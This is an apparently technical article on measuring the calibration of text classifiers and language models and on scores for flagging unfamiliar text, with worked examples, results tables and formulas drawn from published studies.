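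Accuracy, Brier score and ECE should be reported separately for both the familiar and the new text, because they can change independently. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 12.4 points between the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI, but its ECE rose by only 1.7 points. When it judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points between Quora questions and tweets, but its ECE rose by 7.2. It also helps to report average confidence, since ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

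It also helps to sort the wrong answers by confidence, read the most confident ones and count them by label. An overall average can hide that nearly all the confident errors fall in one class.

Finally, calibration results should include the sample size. In the company's earlier test of 100 new messages, 30 of the 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right. The 95% interval around that 60% runs from about 46% to 74%, so the classifier is clearly overconfident at that level. At a confidence of 0.6, 25 of 50 answers were right, and the interval runs from 36% to 64%, so the shortfall could be due to chance. Narrowing the first interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 370 messages with a confidence of 0.9.

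Small samples also inflate ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps and chance gaps never cancel. If a model is perfectly calibrated at confidence $p$ and a bin holds $n$ predictions, the expected gap in that bin is still roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{acc}-p\bigr|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence close to 0.8, its measured ECE will be about 0.03 with ten equally full bins and about 0.10 with a hundred. Desai and Durrett used 10 bins, whereas Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, used 100 with equal numbers of predictions in each. ECE figures are therefore hard to compare between papers. Within one test, the familiar and new samples should have the same size and the same bins, or the smaller sample will tend to look worse calibrated than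 it is. The Brier score avoids this problem because it doesn't use bins.

### A detector of machine-written text

The detector in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a good case for this procedure. It is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a machine wrote a given text. On a benchmark of peer reviews, it caught 99.9% of the machine-written reviews at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones. On MAGE, a much more varied benchmark with ten domains and text from 27 language models, it caught 80.1% at the same false alarm rate.

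They then trained the detector on nine of MAGE's domains and tested it on the tenth. They did this ten times, with 500 human and 500 machine texts in each test. The machine texts came from the same language models as in training, so only the domain was new. In 99.4% of the 10,000 predictions, the detector gave a probability of machine authorship of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Only 69% of these near-certain predictions were right. The detector gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human-written texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written.

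These counts put bounds on the calibration measures. The near-certain predictions have a confidence of at least 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.69, so ECE is between about 0.26 and 0.31. Each near-certain error adds at least 0.95² ≈ 0.90 to the sum of squared errors, so the Brier score is at least 0.27. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every text would give a Brier score of 0.25.

About 3,080 near-certain predictions were wrong, and 3,019 of those were human texts that the detector attributed to a machine. The detector was right about 62% of the time when it was at least 95% sure that a machine had written a text, and at least 94% of the time when it was equally sure of a human author. The overall figure of 69% is therefore too high for machine verdicts and too low for human ones.

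The 62% also depends on half the texts being machine-written. Suppose one in ten of the essays a teacher checks is machine-written, and the detector's error rates stay the same. Then only about 15% of the essays scoring 0.95 or more would be machine-written.

AUROC barely reflects this failure. It averaged 0.934 over the ten domains because machine texts still tended to score higher than human ones, even when both scored above 0.95. The share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell further, to an average of 58.8%, and Shen and colleagues recommend this measure for that reason. But even this measure understates the problem, because holding false alarms to 1% in a new domain requires a threshold fitted to labelled human texts from that domain, which a user usually lacks. A user who keeps the threshold at 0.95 falsely flags 60% of the human texts.

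Across the ten domains, the share of machine texts caught ranged from 27.4% for the news articles in XSum to 86.6% for posts from a debating forum, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Chance variation among 500 machine texts accounts for only about 2 points of that, although the threshold adds some noise because it depends on about five human texts per domain. For predicting performance in a new domain, adding domains would therefore help more than adding texts from these ten.

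### Transfer to other benchmarks

Shen and colleagues also trained a separate detector on each of four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four. FAID contains academic writing, and MIRAGE covers five domains and 17 language models. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of machine texts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
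| Peer reviews | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of its machine texts, so some human texts must score higher than nearly all the machine texts. The MAGE detector was trained on ten domains but caught only 3.8% of FAID's machine texts, so varied training data does not guarantee good detection on new text either. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but the resulting detectors still performed far worse on the held-out benchmark than a detector trained on that benchmark.

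In a separate test on FAID, the detector sorted texts into human, machine and mixed authorship with 93.7% accuracy on familiar material. Accuracy fell only to 92.7% on text from new language models, but to 72.7% on essays from an English exam. Further training on labelled essays brought it back to 91.5%.

However, text from elsewhere is sometimes easier to classify. On HC3, an early collection of human and ChatGPT answers, the MAGE detector caught an average of 89.6% of the machine texts, more than on MAGE itself. A researcher who tested only on HC3 might have concluded that the detector transfers well.

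The researchers first trained a small set of added parameters so that the detector could adapt to a new domain in a few update steps. They then adapted it with ten labelled texts of each kind from the new domain, which raised the average share caught in the leave-one-domain-out test from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the two detectors raised it to 69.0%, about halfway back to the 80.1% on familiar text. The share rose from 27.4% to 42.0% on XSum but fell from 66.2% to 63.6% on ELI5, a set of questions and answers from Reddit.

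The combination improves the ranking but can do little for calibration, as its formula shows:

$$\hat p=w\,p_{\text{original}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{adapted}},\qquad w=2\,|p_{\text{original}}-0.5|$$

The more certain the original detector's prediction is, the more weight it gets. At $p_{\text{original}}=0.95$ the weight is 0.9, so even if the adapted detector gives a probability of 0, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. All 3,019 human texts that the original detector scored at 0.95 or higher therefore still score at least 0.855 for "machine". Anyone who adapts a detector needs to repeat all the measurements afterwards, not just the one the adaptation was meant to improve.

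### What the studies of 2020 to 2022 established

Desai and Durrett gave an early and fairly optimistic account. They compared RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT with two older networks without such pretraining. On familiar text, the pretrained models had an ECE below 3% on every task. On HellaSWAG, the simpler of the older networks had an ECE of 40.4%, against 11.9% for RoBERTa. On the paraphrase tweets, however, RoBERTa's ECE was 9.6%, slightly worse than the 8.4% of one of the older networks.

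*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported almost the opposite for familiar text. Kong and colleagues trained BERT and a smaller convolutional network to sort newsgroup posts into 15 categories. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 9.5% against 4.0%). Fine-tuning may explain the difference from Desai and Durrett's result. Kong and colleagues had about 7,000 training posts and went through them up to ten times, while SNLI has about 549,000 training examples. They argue that a model this large easily overfits a small labelled set and becomes overconfident.

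They also tested whether low confidence could identify posts from five categories that BERT had never seen. They flagged posts with confidence below a threshold, varied the threshold up to 0.5, and averaged the F1 score, which combines the share of unseen posts flagged with the share of flagged posts that are unseen. The average was 2.7%, which means BERT hardly ever gave an unseen post a confidence below 0.5. For film reviews, which differ much more from newsgroup posts, a BERT model trained on all 20 categories reached 21.7%.

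*On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) compares fine-tuned versions of BERT with 4 million to 110 million parameters. On SNLI, the smallest and largest models were almost equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 2.6% and 2.7%. On MNLI, without further training, the smallest had an ECE of 19.6% and the largest 7.3%. Testing only on familiar text would not have revealed this difference.

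Much of the large model's advantage was in accuracy, which fell to 69.9% on MNLI, compared with 47.7% for the small model. Parameter count doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration. ALBERT, a variant that reuses the same parameters in each of its 12 layers, has only 12 million parameters, but its ECE was 8.4%, much closer to that of the largest BERT than to those of the smaller ones. On the paraphrase task, the smallest and largest BERT models were closer, with ECEs of 8.9% and 7.6%.

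Chen and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion that larger models and more pretraining improve calibration. They tested RoBERTa and T5, which writes its answers as text, while changing one factor at a time: the amount of training data, the number of training steps, the model's size, and whether it had any pretraining. At first, accuracy and confidence both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Confidence kept rising after accuracy levelled off, so ECE rose too. They attributed earlier findings that size helps to the use of hard tests, on which accuracy could still improve.

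Their second argument, that larger and pretrained models are more confident in their wrong answers, is weaker evidence, because a classifier can become more confident in its wrong answers while staying perfectly calibrated. On familiar mail, the company's classifier is perfectly calibrated and makes 5 errors at a confidence of 0.9 and 20 at 0.6, so its average confidence in wrong answers is 0.66. A better classifier that was right 95% of the time, always with a confidence of 0.95, would also be perfectly calibrated, but its average confidence in wrong answers would be 0.95. The rise in ECE after accuracy levels off is the stronger reason to doubt that size helps by itself.

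Their T5 results also show why the choice of test set matters. Each model in the table was fine-tuned on one dataset and then tested on that dataset and two others.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Amazon reviews | 91.0% | 95.7% | 4.9% |
| Amazon reviews | SST-5 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 82.8% | 13.5% |
| Amazon reviews | SemEval (tweets) | 55.0% | 76.8% | 21.8% |
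| MNLI | MNLI | 86.5% | 94.9% | 8.4% |
| MNLI | HANS | 55.1% | 92.4% | 37.3% |
| MNLI | ANLI | 31.3% | 85.6% | 54.3% |
| DynaSent | DynaSent | 78.5% | 86.8% | 8.4% |
| DynaSent | Amazon reviews | 86.6% | 95.3% | 8.7% |
| DynaSent | DSC (sentiment) | 90.0% | 94.4% | 4.5% |

Confidence usually falls along with accuracy, but not by enough. From Amazon reviews to tweets, accuracy drops by 36 points and confidence by 19. On HANS, where word overlap is misleading, accuracy drops by 31 points and confidence by less than 3. The error is largest on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models.

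The last three rows show the reverse of the usual order, with training on a hard dataset and testing on easier ones. Calibration improves on DSC, but ECE rises slightly on Amazon reviews, so the results only partly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that calibration improves in this case. The results better support their more cautious conclusion that whether new text makes calibration worse depends on how hard it is compared with the familiar text.

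Underconfidence can produce a similar reversal. If a model is right 90% of the time but has an average confidence of 80%, a moderate loss of accuracy on new text brings its accuracy closer to its confidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) report this pattern in recent image models, which tended to be underconfident on familiar images and could be better calibrated on shifted ones. A lower ECE on new text may therefore mean that a loss of accuracy has offset the model's underconfidence. Comparing average confidence with accuracy on both the familiar and the new text shows whether this happened.

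Chen and colleagues also gave T5 strings of random words, an extreme form of corruption that leaves no right answer. Its average confidence on these strings was 84.5% after fine-tuning on film reviews and 57.0% after fine-tuning on questions from Yahoo. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of the training data. But the number of labels probably matters too, because the lowest possible confidence is 50% with the two film-review labels and 10% with the ten Yahoo topics.

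### Stated confidence in large models

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the calibration of stated confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model estimated its chance of success before answering and the probability that its answer was right afterwards. These are the results for the second estimate:

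| Questions | GPT-5.4: ECE | GPT-5.4: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6: ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.6: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Logic | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Claude's ECE is 0.08 on factual questions but more than three times as high on logic puzzles, so the factual score would be a poor guide to its calibration on the puzzles. Results also depended on when Claude was asked. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, before it solved a mathematics problem and 0.79 afterwards.

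The ECE values in the table do not show how well calibrated either model is on the original datasets, because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. For example, a model that gets 95% of a mathematics dataset right and always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that dataset. If a researcher then discards right answers until they make up 65% of the sample, ECE rises to 0.30, nearly the value for GPT-5.4 on mathematics. AUROC is unaffected if the selection is random among the right answers and among the wrong ones, so it is the safer measure to compare.

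Yang and colleagues kept the natural mix of right and wrong answers and used pairs of datasets with similar questions at different levels of difficulty. They asked three open models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, then compared each estimate with the model's accuracy over 100 attempts. The table gives the mean squared difference for two of the models.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: Brier score | gpt-oss-20b: accuracy | gpt-oss-20b: Brier score |
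|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (easier facts) | 60.4% | 0.246 | 65.1% | 0.120 |
| SimpleQA (harder facts) | 3.1% | 0.467 | 3.9% | 0.189 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6% | 0.046 | 95.8% | 0.025 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 21.0% | 0.409 | 69.1% | 0.058 |

A model that always replied 0.5 could not score worse than 0.25 on this measure. Qwen3-8B scores worse than 0.25 on both harder datasets, although its score on school mathematics is excellent. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, also does worse on harder questions, but by much less. Its accuracy on SimpleQA is as low as Qwen's, so difficulty alone does not determine how overconfident a model is.

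### Estimators that learn from a model's internal state

Anyone with access to a model's internal activations can train a separate estimator of its confidence. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It takes the list of activations $h$ at some layer and computes the probability that the answer is right as

$$p(\text{right}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

where the researcher fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to questions with known outcomes. Probes often beat stated confidence on questions like those used to train them. Kale found this on all three kinds of question, although the comparison of ECE favours the probes, because they trained on the same artificial mix of right and wrong answers as the test, while the language model knew nothing about it.

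Kale then tested how far such estimators transfer. The main method trains one probe on the model's activations after it answers, then trains a second estimator to predict that probe's output from the activations before it answers. The table gives the method's ECE, averaged over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Test questions | 25 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
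| Same dataset | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Another dataset of the same kind | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Another kind of question | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The estimator loses some calibration when it is applied to a new dataset of the same kind, such as a second collection of factual questions, but more training examples reduce the error considerably. Extra examples don't steadily improve calibration when the kind of question changes, such as from factual recall to mathematics. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56 is worse than the score of about 0.50 that an estimator would get by tossing a coin and reporting either 0 or 1.

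A constant is a useful baseline for the other rows too. Between 35% and 65% of the answers in each set are right, so always reporting 0.5 would give an ECE of at most 0.15, lower than any value in the table. The estimators are therefore not well calibrated even on the same dataset. Unlike a constant, though, they can rank answers, with an AUROC on familiar datasets of 0.73 for factual recall and 0.65 for mathematics.

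Yang and colleagues also found that probes do well when the test questions resemble the training questions. They distinguish the same two kinds of departure, to another dataset in the same domain and to another domain. In one of their main tests, which involves a mild shift over time, they trained probes on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and tested them on problems from 2024 to 2026. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's Brier score was 0.058, against 0.409 for stated confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe did worse than stated confidence, with 0.097 against 0.058. The test set had only 90 problems, so these numbers are less certain than those for the larger datasets.

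A low Brier score on a hard dataset can also be misleading. On SimpleQA, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.031, far better than the 0.467 for stated confidence. But the model answers only 3.1% of these questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 3.1% would score at most 0.030. The probe correctly assigned low probabilities overall, but its score gives no evidence that it could distinguish the questions the model would get right from the rest.

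These results look less contradictory given how far each test set is from the training set. New AIME problems have the same format as old ones and require similar methods. The mathematics problems in other languages, on which the calibration method described earlier worked, were also the same kind of task in a new form. Moving from trivia to mathematics, however, changes what makes a question hard. A probe trained on trivia may learn to separate famous names from obscure ones, which has little to do with whether a model will make a mistake in a long calculation.

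Such a probe could fail in two ways, which a small labelled sample can distinguish. The mathematics problems may all lie further along the direction $w$ than the trivia questions did, which pushes every estimate towards 0 or 1. The order of the estimates can still be informative in that case, with AUROC well above 0.5 despite a high ECE, and a new offset $b$ could correct the problem. Alternatively, $w$ may be unrelated to success in mathematics, in which case AUROC is close to 0.5 and a new probe is needed.

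## Choosing and testing a score that flags unfamiliar text

The company needs correct labels to measure calibration on new mail, and it has none when a message arrives. It can compute an OOD score from only the message, one or more models and, usually, a stock of familiar text. If the score ranks unfamiliar messages above familiar ones, the company can send the highest-scoring messages to a person. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the score tends to rank familiar messages above unfamiliar ones.

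### What each score measures

The cheapest score is the classifier's confidence, with low values counting as unfamiliar. It measures how clearly one known label beats the others. The softmax uses only the differences between logits and discards their overall level, which the energy score keeps:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 8, 5 and 5 give a confidence of 0.91, and so do logits of 3, 0 and 0. Their energies are −8.1 and −3.1. The second set counts as more unfamiliar because no label received a large logit, which makes its energy higher. Ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits, since adding a constant to all of them changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Only experiments can therefore show whether energy helps.

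Perplexity requires a language model, usually one fine-tuned on familiar text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 40 means the tokens had a geometric mean probability of 1/40. Perplexity measures how surprising the wording is, regardless of the text's label. Averaging over tokens matters because a text's raw probability depends mostly on its length. Suppose a model trained on long film reviews gives a 230-token review a perplexity of 30 and an unfamiliar 19-token sentence a perplexity of 100. Their log-probabilities are −782 and −87, so the unfamiliar sentence looks much more familiar by raw probability. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports this failure on real data. With IMDb as the familiar text, raw log-probability detected the short SST-2 sentences with an AUROC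 near 0.

A likelihood ratio compares two language models, typically a pretrained one and the same model after fine-tuning on familiar text:

$$\log S(x)=\log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)-\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)$$

The log ratio of a text's probability before fine-tuning to its probability after measures whether the text is more typical of general language than of the company's mail. Length lowers both probabilities, so most of its effect cancels. If fine-tuning raises the average log-probability per token of a familiar 230-token message from −3.5 to −3.1, the log ratio is −92. If it lowers the average for an unfamiliar 19-token message from −4.0 to −4.3, the log ratio is +5.7, so the unfamiliar message correctly scores higher.

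The remaining scores use a network's hidden state, the list of features $h(x)$ it computes for a text. The Mahalanobis distance, described earlier, measures how far $h(x)$ lies from the nearest class average, and it works best if each class forms a single cloud of roughly the same shape. The nearest-neighbour distance needs no such assumption. It scales every hidden state to length 1, finds the $k$-th closest familiar text, and takes the distance to it:

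$$d_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad z=\frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

### Perplexity and confidence on 14 pairs of datasets

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with confidence on 12 background shifts and two semantic shifts. For each pair of datasets, they used only the familiar one to fine-tune RoBERTa as a classifier and the smallest GPT-2, which is similar in size, as a language model. The last column gives the change in the classifier's accuracy, in points.

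| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity (AUROC) | Confidence (AUROC) | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | −6.3 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 0.866 | 0.618 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 |
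| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 0.814 | 0.555 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | 0.602 | 0.789 | No label fits |
| Four DBpedia classes | Ten other DBpedia classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | No label fits |

Perplexity has a higher AUROC than confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts and a lower one on both semantic shifts. This fits the earlier derivation, in which background features drop out of the label probabilities. To catch 95% of the IMDb reviews, a detector based on perplexity would also flag 8.6% of the familiar SST-2 sentences, while one based on confidence would flag 76.5%. On DBpedia, perplexity does better than confidence at this 95% level despite its lower AUROC, so the ranking of two scores can depend on how many unfamiliar texts the company wants to catch.

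The table also shows that the AUROC of confidence is more closely related to the loss of accuracy than the AUROC of perplexity is. Across the 12 background shifts, the correlation is about 0.75 for confidence and about 0.3 for perplexity. The sample is small, with 12 pairs built from six datasets, but there is a good reason for the difference.

### Why a calibrated classifier can be a poor detector

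Suppose the company's classifier is calibrated on familiar mail and gives half of it a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.6. Suppose it is also calibrated on mail from a new source, where a share $a$ of the messages gets 0.9 and the rest get 0.6. Its accuracy there is $0.6+0.3a$. With ties counting half, low confidence detects the new mail with

$$\text{AUROC}=0.5\,(1-a)+0.25=0.75-0.5a$$

If $a$ is one half, accuracy stays at 75% and the AUROC is 0.5. If $a$ is 0.4, accuracy is 72% and the AUROC is 0.55. Even if every new message got a confidence of 0.6 and accuracy fell by 15 points, the AUROC would reach only 0.75. When a classifier is rightly confident on new text, a confidence-based detector can barely distinguish that text from familiar text.

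Results on the genres of MNLI fit this closely. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five genres and tested it on the other four. The AUROC of confidence stayed between 0.45 and 0.59 in all 20 cases. It was lowest for the classifier trained on Slate magazine articles and tested on government documents, where accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.8%. Training on telephone conversations and testing on Slate articles gave the highest AUROC, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.6%. The AUROC of perplexity ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

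Whether such a result is a failure depends on what the flag is for. Confidence is nearly useless here if the company wants to know that its mail has changed. But if the goal is to avoid wrong answers, perplexity can create more unnecessary work. Set to catch 95% of the Yelp reviews, it would send people a large amount of text that the SST-2 classifier labels correctly 94% of the time. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier may be a better response to a background shift than detecting it.

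### Challenge sets and repetition

Both scores do much worse on text designed to expose a model's weaknesses. Arora and colleagues used IMDb as the familiar text for the edited film reviews below, and MNLI for everything else.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity (AUROC) | Confidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS templates with misleading word overlap | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| Film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | 0.535 | 0.637 |
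| One misspelt word | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| "and false is not true" added | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| One word replaced by its antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 0.275 | 0.758 |

Most of these changes are easy to detect with training examples of both familiar and unfamiliar text. A simple word-count classifier trained this way had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on every set except the edited reviews, where it reached 0.775. Those edits are small and natural, which makes them hard to find by any method.

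Perplexity fails badly on repetition because repeated words are easy to predict. Suppose a sentence pair has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 40, and someone adds 20 more tokens by repeating "and true is true" five times. If the first four added tokens have a probability of 0.01 each and the other 16 have 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text drops to about 10, so the odd text looks more ordinary than the original. The antonym set has the same effect because the second sentence repeats nearly all of the first.

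The company could flag text with unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high. This would catch crude repetition, but a sender could evade the detector by adding just enough repetition to strange content to bring its perplexity into the normal range. Arora and colleagues warn that repetition could be used to attack such detectors.

### Uncertainty about the label

Confidence and energy both measure uncertainty about which known label fits, so Li and colleagues' objection to uncertainty-based detectors applies to them. A customer's message that says "the parcel never came and you billed me twice" is familiar, but its label is uncertain. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, familiar photographs that showed several objects had much higher uncertainty than other familiar photographs, and the scores could barely separate them from photographs of unseen classes (an AUROC of about 0.6).

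Unfamiliar text can also get high confidence. Li and colleagues tested BART, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning it on MNLI, where they report 96.3% accuracy. They scored inputs by confidence, energy, the largest logit or the entropy of the label probabilities, and chose thresholds that let 95% of familiar inputs pass. With each of these scores, between 95% and 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, whose text comes from image captions, also passed as familiar, which is no better than a random score would do. For QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the figure is 83% to 88% in the paper's detailed results but above 92% in its main text.

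The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks because, in the 14-pair comparison, a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI still labelled 80.4% of SNLI correctly, so most of the SNLI examples that pass would probably get the right answer. QNLI is a stronger example for the objection because its inputs pair a question with a sentence that may contain the answer, and the model was not trained on that task.

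### What a text's probability leaves out

A language model's estimate of $p(x)$ does not depend on label uncertainty, but as the rambling complaint showed earlier, $p(\text{OOD}\mid x)$ depends on the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ is the distribution of the new text. Li and colleagues use an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, new inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a variance of 1. Then

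$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=e^{2x-2}$$

The inputs 3 and −3 are equally improbable under the familiar distribution, so a detector based on $p(x)$ gives them the same score. But 3 is about 55 times as likely under the new distribution as under the familiar one, while −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the familiar one. As a score for detecting new inputs, the exact density $p(x)$ has an AUROC of 0.86, and the ratio of the two densities has an AUROC of 0.92. A better model of the familiar inputs cannot close this gap, because $p(x)$ is already exact. Detection would improve with a badly wrong model whose mean was far below 0, because a low probability would then indicate a large $x$.

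Density also depends on details that don't matter to the company. Suppose half its messages name one of 1,000 products and the other half name one of 10 delivery firms, all equally common within their half. Each product name is 100 times rarer than each firm's name, so messages about products look less familiar, although both kinds are routine. Li and colleagues make this point with a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. The company needs a description of each message that keeps the differences it cares about and drops the rest, and choosing one requires some idea of what the new text will be like.

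### Remedies for the standard scores

Li and colleagues also examined five common remedies. They tested them on images, so their results are only indirect evidence about text.

**Outlier exposure** adds a set of outliers to the training data and rewards the classifier for spreading its probability evenly over the $K$ labels when it sees one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\log p(k\mid x)\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p(j\mid x')\Bigr]$$

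Here $k$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. The method improved detection on most datasets with unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes. If the company trains its classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar wording, the classifier may no longer recognise a billing complaint about a new product.

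**An added "other" class** gives the classifier a label for everything outside its known classes. One network was trained to distinguish keyboards, porcupines and "other", using cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. It correctly labeled bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

**Ensembles and Bayesian methods** use many plausible models $\theta$ instead of one, and treat disagreement between them as the sign of unfamiliar input. They split the total uncertainty, measured by the entropy $H$, into two parts:

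$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(k\mid x,\theta)]\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(k\mid x,\theta))\bigr]+I(K;\theta)$$

If two models each assign a probability of 0.5 to billing and 0.5 to returns, all the uncertainty is in the first term on the right, and the message is ambiguous. If one model assigns a probability of 1 to billing and the other assigns 1 to returns, all the uncertainty is in the second term, the disagreement. But disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, because fewer models remain plausible, and those that remain may make similar predictions on unfamiliar inputs too. When Li and colleagues gave a Bayesian classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks more training data, it became worse at detecting other objects.

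**Hybrid scores** combine hidden states with logits or confidence. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to confidence helped some networks detect images of textures but gave no consistent gain on two other datasets. If neither score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, their sum will not either.

Scale helped most reliably. Larger models with broader pretraining learned more features that distinguish unfamiliar images. But progress was slow on the hardest dataset, and even with the largest model, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images scored more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC.

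The experiments by Li and colleagues support the claim that each remedy depends on the unfamiliar inputs resembling, to some degree, what the developers anticipated. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that the whole approach is misspecified. The requirement is easy to meet when developers can anticipate the inputs well. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which outlier exposure helped a question-answering system, and a company that knows what product it will launch next can write sample messages about it.

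### Where simple scores work well

Standard scores do well on many realistic changes of text without any of these additions. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on news headlines from seven categories and compared eight scores. The table shows the AUROC of four of them. ViM uses both the hidden state and the logits.

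| Unfamiliar text | Confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from other categories | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 | 0.892 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| Languages other than English | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| Random words from the known categories | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.676 | 0.607 |
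| Random words from other categories | 0.805 | 0.849 | 0.887 | 0.861 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the eight scores on every dataset in this comparison, and energy always beat confidence. A company that already has a classifier can replace confidence with energy by changing one line of code. In a different test, where the classifier was trained only on computer topics and then given posts about politics, the hybrid score ViM did better than nearest neighbour, with an AUROC of 0.986 against 0.970.

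These scores can miss text that has familiar vocabulary but no meaning. Baran and colleagues made such text by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category, such as sports or politics. No score detected it well when the words came from known categories, apparently because the classifier could still recognise the topic. A language model's perplexity might work better because it depends on word order, but the benchmark did not include it.

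The pretrained RoBERTa that Uppaal and colleagues tested did even better on text from other domains. Both distances had an AUROC of at least 0.988 in separating newsgroup posts from each of seven other datasets. The choice of distance mattered for unseen news categories, where nearest neighbour scored 0.816 before fine-tuning and 0.925 after, compared with 0.550 and 0.877 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance may have done worse because it relies on class averages, which are a poor guide to where familiar text lies when the classes don't form separate clusters. After fine-tuning, both distances also beat confidence and energy.

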